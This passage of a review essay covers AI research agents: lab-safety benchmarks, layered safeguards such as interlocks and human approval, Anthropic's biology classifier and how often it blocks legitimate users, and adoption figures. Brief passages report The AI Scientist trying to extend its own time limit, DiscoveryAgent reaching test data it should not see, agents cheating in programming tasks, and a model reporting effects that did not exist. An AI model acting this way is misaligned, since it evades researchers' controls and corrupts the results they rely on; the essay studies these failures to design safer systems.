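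Rerunning an experiment is a more independent check than asking another model to read about it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a society of about ten thousand agents in which designated skeptics compete for funds to replicate or refute results. The skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

In this society, one laboratory reported that growing a language model from a smaller trained one reached the same quality with about 30% less computing than training from scratch. It ran each version with three random seeds, and the gap between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences among the runs from scratch. But when several laboratories that had never communicated tested whether growing the model is still better after counting the computing used to train the small model, they disagreed. Repeating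 an experiment with new seeds measures only random variation, not the effect of choices that each laboratory made once and kept fixed.

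## Tests of physical danger and misuse

When an AI system controls laboratory equipment, a wrong command can break an instrument, waste a scarce sample or hurt someone before any person has read it. Unlike a false result, which another laboratory can correct later, an injury cannot be undone. King lists the direct connection between reasoning and dangerous physical actions among the risks of AI scientists.

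Commands that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a robot is allowed to seal vials and heat them to 90 °C. Sealing a vial is safe, and so is heating an open one, but if the agent seals a vial of liquid and then heats it, pressure builds up and the glass may burst. A filter that checks each command separately would approve both.

Equipment that accepts 30 commands allows 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 sequences of three, so people can hardly review them all in advance. A rule about the equipment's state, such as keeping the heater off while a lid is sealed, works better because it covers every sequence that leads there, provided someone has anticipated that state. Deliberate misuse raises a similar problem because a person can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, none of which reveals the purpose.

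### A classification of risks

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, a perspective article in *Nature Communications*, classify the dangers in three ways:

| Basis | Categories |
|---|---|
| User intent | Openly malicious requests, malicious requests in disguise, unintended consequences of legitimate work |
| Scientific field | Chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot striking someone), informational, emerging technology |
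| Effect on the environment | Natural environment, human health, society and the economy |

One event can fall into several categories. If an agent on a legitimate project chooses the wrong reaction conditions and releases a toxic gas, the event is an unintended consequence in chemistry that affects human health and perhaps the natural environment. The classification by intent matters most for choosing a safeguard, because refusing malicious requests would not prevent an accident like this one, which began with a legitimate request.

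Tang and colleagues argue that developers should put risk control before autonomy. They want the focus to move from the safety of a system's output to that of its behaviour, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A procedure can also look correct at every step and still produce a dangerous by-product, which experienced chemists often foresee but an agent may not.

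One proposal would limit the actions available to an agent, start it on well-understood, low-risk tasks, and widen its scope as it meets safety targets. Human experts would approve critical steps. The proposal also includes certificates for developers and licences for users, by analogy with car makers and drivers.

The main objection to more thorough checks is that they make a system slower, as Tang and colleagues accept, and a laboratory that waits for approval at every step loses much of the benefit of automation. Automation can itself reduce danger by keeping people away from hazardous materials. Tang and colleagues support their argument with examples and did not test attacks on existing systems. They do not think their analysis applies to robustly designed systems with comprehensive safeguards. Tests are needed to establish whether current systems fit that description.

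### Questions about laboratory safety

The simplest evaluations test models' knowledge. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in biology, chemistry and physics, written using sources such as US workplace-safety rules. For each scenario, a model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action. GPT-4o helped draft the material, and human experts checked it.

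The 19 models tested are now old. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model reached 70% on hazard identification, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 67.85%. Models covered common hazards fairly well (70% on average) but did worse on improper operation of equipment (53%) and on the accidents most likely to happen (56%).

In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o mentioned fire repeatedly but left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues found that such misplaced priorities were also the most common cause of wrong answers in the multiple-choice questions.

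Part of GPT-4o-mini's lead came from writing longer lists, which matched more of the expected hazards. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. Giving models extra reference material did not reliably raise their scores, and it lowered those of several leading models, perhaps because the general information distracted them from the details of the scenario.

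### Agents with simulated instruments

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciSafetyBench, which tests how agents handle risky research projects. It includes 240 research tasks in six fields. Some requests are openly malicious, some conceal a harmful aim, some could cause harm by accident, and some are risky to carry out whatever the aim. Another 120 tasks involve 30 simulated instruments. Each instrument is a function with settings, such as reactor temperature, and a list of hazardous settings or combinations.

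SafeScientist, the agent system that Zhu and colleagues tested on the benchmark, has separate monitors for the user's prompt, the agents' discussion, tool use and the finished paper. An LLM judge rated it about 35% safer than earlier AI-scientist frameworks.

These monitors do not pass on their warnings. If the first one marks a project as risky, the agent that plans the experiment does not receive the warning. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared record of all earlier warnings and a check that evaluates each proposed tool call together with the calls before it. Depending on the risk, the check allows the call, suggests a safer alternative or blocks it.

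| Share of tool calls judged safe | Model alone | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2% | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 79.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 81.2% | 94.7% |

Most of SciTrace's improvement over SafeScientist came from checking the whole sequence. With Qwen2.5, this check alone raised the share of safe calls from 78.1% to 89.7%, while the shared record alone raised it to 79.2%. SciTrace also caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that SafeScientist's tool monitor missed.

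Even a 94.7% safety rate is low for a laboratory. If an agent makes ten risky calls like these, each with an independent 94.7% chance of being safe, there is a 42% chance that at least one is unsafe. Ordinary projects contain fewer risky calls, so their rate of unsafe calls should be lower. Because the benchmark consists of risky tasks, it doesn't measure how often the checks would obstruct harmless work. In SciTrace, the same model does the research and checks its safety, so the check can miss the same dangers as the research. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may behave quite differently.

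### Judging hazards through a robot's cameras

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, adds recordings from a robot's point of view. It covers 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure for hazardous vapours), recorded by cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists. The study tested more than 30 models with multiple-choice questions on perception, reasoning and planning, and with a more open format in which the model had to name the hazards, explain them and write a plan. The correct plan might be to carry on, check something first, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

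Scores fell by 32% on average from the first format to the second.

| | Multiple-choice score | Open-format safety score | Severe hazards underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of any model, 53.7. The score is the average of ten measures, not the percentage of cases in which the model acts safely, and some of the measures penalise a model for naming hazards that the experts did not list. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors on the experts' list, but only 42% of the factors it named were on that list. The last column is more informative because a missed hazard can injure someone, whereas a needless warning wastes time. GPT-5.2 underestimated about a third of the severe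 hazards, roughly six times the human rate.

The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware, which a laboratory robot encounters constantly. These results are from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

### From safe answers to safe conduct

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores in LABSHIELD, but their open-format scores differed by almost ten points. In a multiple-choice question, the model can see that there is a hazard to consider and has the right answer among a few options, whereas an agent running an experiment has to notice the hazard unprompted while working towards another goal.

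An agent that knows a rule may still break it. In Vaid's programming experiments, most agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, even though the instructions forbade cheating. An agent could similarly skip a safety check if it sees in a shared log that doing so saved time.

*Labference* (2026), a benchmark of how well reasoning leads to action in robotic laboratories, points out that LABSHIELD still relies on questions about recorded scenes. A plan can pass such a test and still fail during execution, for example if a gripper slips.

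Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to measure their rate just by running real experiments and counting them. Even a system with a 1% chance of a serious accident per run has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers therefore have to simulate dangerous conditions, or reproduce them with harmless substitutes, and check that the safeguards respond.

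### Layers of protection

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, cites the poor benchmark scores as a reason to build safety into the laboratory's architecture instead of relying on the model's judgment. The laboratory should intercept an unsafe command regardless of why the model issued it.

One method it uses is a control barrier function, which limits how fast equipment may approach a dangerous state. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C. If T is its temperature, a rule might allow heating no faster than

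0.1 × (80 − T) degrees per minute.

The reactor is allowed to warm by up to 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, but by only 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. The permitted rate falls to zero at the temperature limit, so the agent cannot exceed the limit, whatever it plans. The rule works only if the thermometer is accurate.

One safeguard is an interlock, a device that physically prevents a dangerous operation. An interlock might cut a heater's power when a separate sensor detects overheating, or stop a robot arm when someone opens its enclosure. It works without AI and should not accept commands from the agent. The AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit show why a system should not be able to edit its own restrictions.

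*PUDA* (2026) describes software that applies this principle to commands. An agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but only human-reviewed code moves the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. The software checks that the command exists and has the right structure. A well-formed command can still contain a dangerous temperature, so PUDA leaves device-specific limits to the reviewed code, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review.

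The agent can also wait for human approval before it moves instruments, applies voltage, heats a reactor or uses up samples. Approval makes most sense for steps like these, which can be hard or impossible to reverse. If people have to approve hundreds of trivial steps, they will probably stop reading them. They should also see the exact command, because the agent's explanation of it may be wrong. People should decide which steps need approval, because a model that underestimates a third of severe hazards would often fail to ask.

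An emergency stop is for cases where the other layers have failed. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which people prepared the samples and approved the limits of the campaign, and an agent then ordered measurements, analysed them and rejected poor ones. The system's emergency stop blocks new jobs and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop. The developers have not yet tested whether a predefined bad condition would pause a campaign and trigger human review. Blocking new jobs does not necessarily make a running process safe. A hot reactor may need its cooling to continue, so engineers have to decide in advance what each machine should do when the stop is triggered.

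Several layers of protection can make accidents very rare if the layers fail independently. Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 commands, hazard rules miss 10% of these, human approvers miss 20% of the rest, and the interlock fails 1% of the time. One command in five million then causes an accident. If the approvers trust the rules and miss everything the rules miss, the rate rises to one in a million. Interlocks are valuable mainly because they share few causes of failure with the software.

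### Restricting dual-use biology

Interlocks protect against accidents but do little to stop a user with harmful aims, who may control the laboratory, so developers also restrict what their models will help with. Deciding what to restrict is hard when knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

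Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments indicated Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic therefore released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers examine requests and outputs, and when one detects restricted biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, takes over. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the rerouting quickly provoked a backlash from AI researchers.

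A hypothetical example shows why such a filter stops so many legitimate users. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 5,000 harmless requests for every malicious one it received. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. A cut of that size would reduce the 5,000 in the example to about 750. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report what share of them the classifier misses.

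The change mostly helped people with questions about health, education and clinical work. Fable 5 continued to hand off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When Anthropic published its protein-binder results later that month, it confirmed that protein design was still unavailable to general users of Fable 5. Scientists without special access therefore could not use the company's most capable public model for the kind of work Anthropic was presenting as a success.

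The loss depends on how much weaker the substitute is. In the binder test, the less capable Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Mythos Preview when both worked on all the targets at once. If this holds for Opus 5, the block hinders protein designers less than it seems to, but it also prevents less misuse. The gap may be larger in other areas of biology.

Anthropic handles professional use by verifying users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) states that the two share the same underlying model and that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also gives approved users of Anthropic's other models, Opus and Sonnet, more permissive biology safeguards.

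Vetting can distinguish between two users who type the same request, which a classifier often cannot do. But it takes time, lets a company decide who gets access, and may be hardest for small groups outside established institutions. An approved organisation can also have a careless or malicious member. Vetting does not prevent accidents, so an approved laboratory that connects the model to robots still needs safety interlocks.

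## How widely the systems are used, and the case for testing them first

Most scientists who use AI use it as an assistant. There are good figures on this kind of use, but hardly any on autonomous discovery systems, so people debating the case for testing them before wide adoption don't know how widely they are already used.

### Assistants in daily research

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, that the respondents worked in the US and the UK. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up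 scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Ideas now accumulate faster than many laboratories can test them. In the survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Checking AI output also takes up part of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, or more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours.

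In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They often asked it to propose broad directions, but usually supplied specific research questions themselves and asked it to refine or evaluate them. They followed up on about a third of the answers, for example by asking for a check or a revision. They may have checked others outside the chat, so this figure doesn't show how many answers they accepted without checking.

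The team also surveyed 251 of these scientists. Xu Yue (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports that they thought ChatGPT made them almost twice as fast at research tasks, but about 45% said the time spent checking and correcting answers limited its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Everyone surveyed had also chosen to sign up for the plan.

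Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in the ordinary Claude products and 48.1% in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists surveyed for the study considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

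### The missing figures on autonomous systems

None of these figures covers autonomous discovery systems alone. The best evidence on those systems concerns their availability. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. The announcement does not include how many scientists use Co-Scientist or how many of its hypotheses reach a laboratory. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the papers about Co-Scientist and Robin, describes both systems as assistants to researchers, not replacements.

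The Claude Code sessions fall somewhere in between. A scientist who asks a coding agent to analyse a dataset may think of it as an assistant, but the agent can choose and run many analyses before reporting one. This makes post-hoc selection possible even without a closed loop, so some of the risks described in earlier sections have probably spread further than fully autonomous systems have.

Published papers are also a poor guide to how widely the systems are used. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, sees a huge gap between how much scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it. Xu reports his view that most journals allow such use if authors declare it, but few authors do. If scientists disclose the use of agents to run their analyses just as rarely, a count of declared cases will be far too low.

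### More papers on fewer topics

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. In arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase but does not estimate their share of it. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

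On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors with advanced AI tools. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, submitters may also have only three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Avasthi objects that the capacity of human moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month. The cap is blunt because it treats a careful group with three good papers the same as an author who generated three poor ones overnight.

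AI also seems to affect what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify research papers that had made use of AI. James Evans, a sociologist, is one of the senior members of the team. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite the results from 41.3 million papers:

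| Measure | Difference associated with AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Range of topics studied collectively | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

Individual scientists therefore appear to gain while the field studies a slightly narrower range of topics. AI may not have caused all of the difference in output, since productive, well-funded scientists may also adopt new tools sooner. The comparison also covers all kinds of AI methods, most of them much older than research agents. The 4.63% contraction is small, but Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions. However, their respondents reported more insights from other fields, which would counteract narrowing.

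### The argument for studying the systems first

The case for testing these systems before they are widely adopted depends on claims about how errors spread and how hard they are to undo, and some of these claims are better supported than others.

Wrong results can keep circulating after someone exposes them. In a recent example from research done by humans, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a study in November 2024, and Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) cited it the following April. In May, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The magazine added a note to its article, but not everyone who repeats a finding goes back to correct it.

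Language models are another route by which false claims can survive. King points out that a journal may retract a paper after reviews, databases and the training data of language models have already absorbed it. The retraction does not change models that have already been trained, and a discovery system running on one of them may use the false claim to choose its next experiment. Bisht and colleagues cite two findings that make this more worrying. In one, models trained on AI-generated text over successive generations lost variety, particularly at the rare extremes. In the other, a model acquired another model's systematic tendency from sequences of numbers alone, so inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem. Neither study measured how often a false scientific claim survives in this way.

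The argument also assumes that output grows faster than the capacity to check it. Suppose a field can properly check 20% of its results, and output grows by 40% a year while checking grows by 10%. After three years, the field can check 20% × (1.1/1.4)³, or just under 10%, of its results. The growth in arXiv submissions and in the backlog of hypotheses makes this assumption plausible for much of science. It is weakest in mathematics, where proof checkers can keep up, and it could weaken elsewhere if AI systems become good at checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, so critics of the technology are not the only ones concerned.

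There is less evidence that habits are hard to reverse. A laboratory that buys expensive robots will want to keep using them, and students who never learn to analyse data themselves will find it hard to take that work back from AI systems. Bisht and colleagues also worry that researchers will favour problems that suit the tool because they are easy to measure and have plenty of data. But some habits change quickly. Laboratories replace language models every few months, and arXiv changed its rules for all submitters on a single day. Adoption is probably harder to reverse when it changes skills, buildings or careers than when it changes only software.

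People may also overestimate how well they understand what an AI system has told them. Codreanu and colleagues cite Messeri and Crockett (2024) for the worry that scientists will have such "illusions of understanding". Scientists under such an illusion would not notice that they needed to slow down. Many of the misleading explanations in earlier sections were fluent and plausible, including the one that attributed a difference in photon counts to the shape of a particle shower. Researchers could measure whether heavy users of discovery systems overestimate their understanding, for instance by asking them to predict the result of a new experiment and comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

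### Objections and replies

#### Human scientists make the same mistakes

Human scientists p-hack, defend favourite theories and publish results that often fail to replicate, as happened when Eve tested cancer claims. So it would make little sense to hold AI systems to a standard that people don't meet.

Bisht and colleagues reply that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, including peer review, replication and the damage that errors do to a reputation. These checks can also be applied to an AI system's claims, so the reply works only if they catch AI errors less reliably than human ones. That might be the case because of the volume of AI claims, or because different AI systems may make the same mistakes, in which case asking a second system adds little.

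Bisht and colleagues tested a related point in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, roughly half on materials science and half on biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper. The researchers then computed an effective number of distinct hypotheses, which is 1 if all ten mean the same thing and 10 if they have nothing in common.

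| Source of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Switching from one model to ten therefore added less than one distinct hypothesis. Some of the similarity must come from the task, because any two extensions of the same paper will share its subject and vocabulary. The experiment included only models, so it does not show that ten human scientists would have disagreed more. It also measured similarity in new ideas, not in errors. Still, a laboratory that consults several models should not expect their opinions to be very independent.

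#### Delay has costs

If a discovery system works, delaying its use also delays treatments and materials that people need. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) points out that the US scientific workforce grew more than sevenfold over the past half-century, while the social progress expected from that growth slowed. King considers AI the only feasible way to make science productive enough to deal with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI systems can search spaces of possible theories too large for people to explore, such as families of gravitational theories. On this view, some discoveries will not be made until the systems are used.

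How much a test costs depends on how soon a laboratory would have noticed the problem anyway. Suppose a reliable system saves a laboratory 10 days of work a month, and an unreliable one wastes 5 days a month on false leads until someone notices and switches it off. The chance that the system is unreliable is 30%. A three-month trial that always gives the right verdict postpones the benefits of a reliable system, at an average cost of

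0.7 × 3 × 10 = 21 days.

Adopting the system at once wastes an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 days for every month that a problem goes unnoticed. The trial is therefore worthwhile if an unreliable system would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 14 months.

An error that crashes a program is noticed in far less than 14 months, but a wrong drug target can look right for much longer, until a clinical trial fails. The calculation counts only the laboratory's own losses. If the laboratory publishes its false leads, other groups will waste time on them too. Counting that wasted time shortens the break-even time for science as a whole, but it gives the laboratory no extra reason to test. Funders and journals have more reason to care about losses to other groups, which is an argument for having them set testing requirements.

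#### Some failures appear only in use

No test would have anticipated every way The AI Scientist could mishandle a time limit. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which the research system gained access to test data it should not have seen while it was developing a model. A separate auditing agent exposed this. The researchers found the round in which it had happened, restored the project to an earlier state, tightened the system's isolation and reran the affected work.

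This supports the objection, since the failure came up during real research. But the team could undo the damage only because the system had saved a checkpoint of every step. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to choose between testing a system and using it. It can start with problems where mistakes would do little harm, provided it keeps records that let it find and reverse them.

#### Tests go out of date

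By the time a careful study appears, laboratories may have moved on to newer models. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment, the bias towards assigned beliefs did not appear in two newer models. Anyone who had delayed adoption because of the original result would have been responding to a problem that had largely gone away. But when asked for a compelling finding, one of those newer models readily reported effects that did not exist. A new model can lack an old fault and have a different one, so outdated results are a reason to repeat the test rather than skip it.

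Chauhan's twin universes or a set of datasets with shuffled labels can be used to test each new model, as long as the answers stay out of its training data. Safeguards against the winner's curse and multiple testing will also remain useful, because those problems do not depend on the model.

### Three views of autonomy

Bisht and colleagues argue that current agents are unfit for autonomous work in the natural sciences, and that larger models or better scaffolds will not fix this. They make an exception for mathematics, where checking is fast. They also support using AI as a "co-scientist", meaning that people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results.

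One reason Bisht and colleagues give is that published papers leave out much of what a scientist knows. An experienced chemist can recognise a curve with the wrong shape and knows which recipes produce impurities that the paper does not mention. Scientists publish few of their failed attempts, so a language model learns little about when to give up on an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

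Bisht and colleagues also argue that training models to give answers people like pushes the models towards consensus. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers believed was impossible. They resisted the finding for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the observation. That is possible, but many human experts also dismissed it.

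Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They argue that scaffolds cannot help, but they rely on a narrow comparison by Ríos-García and colleagues, and EpiCompass later produced clear gains. They say that current agents have no way to use physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. Robin did use laboratory results to propose further drugs and experiments, though its underlying language model stayed the same. They also note that, by the time of publication, independent researchers had made 736 of the 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this figure doesn't show how often the predictions fail.

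King is far more optimistic. He thinks the components of an AI scientist are largely available and the main problem is integrating them. He also thinks the Nobel Turing Challenge, an effort to build systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, is ahead of schedule. He accepts that people are still better at hands-on experimental judgment and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. He wants AI scientists to keep a record of every failed experiment, which would supply some of the knowledge that Bisht and colleagues find missing.

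In practice, King and Bisht and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. King wants rigorous evaluation and human authorisation of hazardous steps, and Bisht and colleagues consider autonomous AI scientists a goal worth pursuing. They differ on whether the present kind of language model can achieve that goal. More telling evidence would come from a system that detects an unexpected laboratory result without a person pointing it out, revises its explanation and makes a new prediction that another laboratory confirms. Better benchmark scores alone will not settle the question.

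Queen and colleagues take a position between the two. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, tests one hypothesis at a time without supervision. Between rounds, a scientist reads the accumulated evidence and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. The scientist can also question an audit agent, which has access to the code, data and logs but takes no part in the research.

On a task to predict the effects of changes to proteins, a version of the system steered by an expert did better than an autonomous run, and only one of 106 existing methods beat the steered version. In a test with inserted errors, people with an audit agent reported errors matching the inserted ones at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code. The developers ran these tests on their own system. Inserted errors may also be easier for an auditor to recognise than natural ones, and a comparison with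 one autonomous run cannot show whether the steered version did better because of the steering or by luck. Still, the results suggest that human involvement is more useful when the person has good tools for checking, since people who had only the finished paper and code missed most of the inserted errors.

### Testing in practice

An evaluation can start by separating autonomy from capability, reliability and risk, as King does. A system that finds an excellent material in one run out of ten is capable but unreliable. A system that never finds anything is useless, even if it is safe because it always stays within its operating limits. A single overall score would hide these differences.

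A laboratory could then require more evidence before each increase in autonomy. The levels below are King's, and the tests come from earlier sections, where they proved informative.

| Autonomy | What to test first | What people continue to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2: single or linked tasks | The laboratory's own past problems with known answers | Which hypotheses to test and what the results mean |
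| Level 3: closed loop within a set question | Full runs on samples with no effect, and runs with a planted equipment fault | The question, the operating limits and what to publish |
| Level 4: a research programme | Predictions recorded in advance and repeated by another laboratory | Goals, resources and points of review |

The number of checks matters as much as their kind. If a laboratory checks 59 randomly chosen conclusions and finds all of them correct, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the system's conclusions are false, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To get below 1%, it would need to check 299 and find no errors. A software project could check that many, but few biology laboratories could, so at the higher levels biology laboratories will have to rely more on limits and records and less on a measured error rate.

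King wants readers to be able to trace a conclusion back through the statistical result, the processed data, the raw measurements, the protocol and the state of the instrument to the original decision to run the experiment. The record should also include physical evidence. A robot's log entry that it dispensed 100 microlitres shows only that the software issued the command, whereas a balance or a flow sensor can confirm that the liquid arrived. Some commercial products already keep part of such a record. In *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Anthropic promises an auditable history of how the software produced every output. Such a history helps only if someone reads it, and a company's description of its product does not replace an outside test.

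Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before running a simulation or an automated experiment. People find preregistration laborious, but an agent could do it with one automatic request. The repository would show how many hypotheses failed before one succeeded. It would also collect the negative results that are missing from training data.

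Under the proposal, an agent could still explore the data before registering its hypothesis. The software that holds the data could prevent this by refusing access until it has received a registration. An agent could also register thousands of vague hypotheses so that one is bound to fit. To guard against this, readers would have to judge each success against everything the same system had registered.

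Laboratories also need a rule for choosing which of a system's proposals to test, since they cannot test them all. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests weighing how plausible a hypothesis is, how much the work would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to computing time, because simulations and model calls cost money even when ideas are easy to generate.

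### Rules of journals, funders and governments

Existing rules mostly concern people's use of AI, and compliance seems poor. Many journals require authors to declare AI use and restrict or forbid it in peer review. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's data used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik finds somewhat worrying. Some of those manuscripts may have been the scientists' own drafts, which no journal forbids them to check.

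The strictest relevant rule is in medicine, where clinical trials must be preregistered because false positives can lead to deaths. The rule applies whether a person or a machine proposed the treatment. A drug candidate from a discovery system therefore undergoes a demanding check before general use in patients, but it can enter the literature or influence other laboratories' plans before that check.

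Some governments and funders are promoting AI in science while they are still gathering evidence about it. Bisht and colleagues note that the US Department of Energy and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency are funding autonomous AI researchers. The US National Science Foundation has made AI a research priority. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes a national survey planned as part of the UK government's AI for Science Strategy. The survey will cover how researchers use AI and how policy can support responsible use. If it separately covers systems that choose and run their own experiments, it could supply the missing adoption figures.

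None of these measures requires anyone to test a discovery system before using it for research. Funders could require this without new laws by asking applicants which level of autonomy they plan to use, how the system performed on problems with known answers, and who will keep the logs. Journals could require the complete logs and code, as Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah propose. Small laboratories would find these requirements harder to meet than large ones would, so a shared set of tests, rerun for each new model by an independent group, would be cheaper and fairer than having each applicant devise their own.
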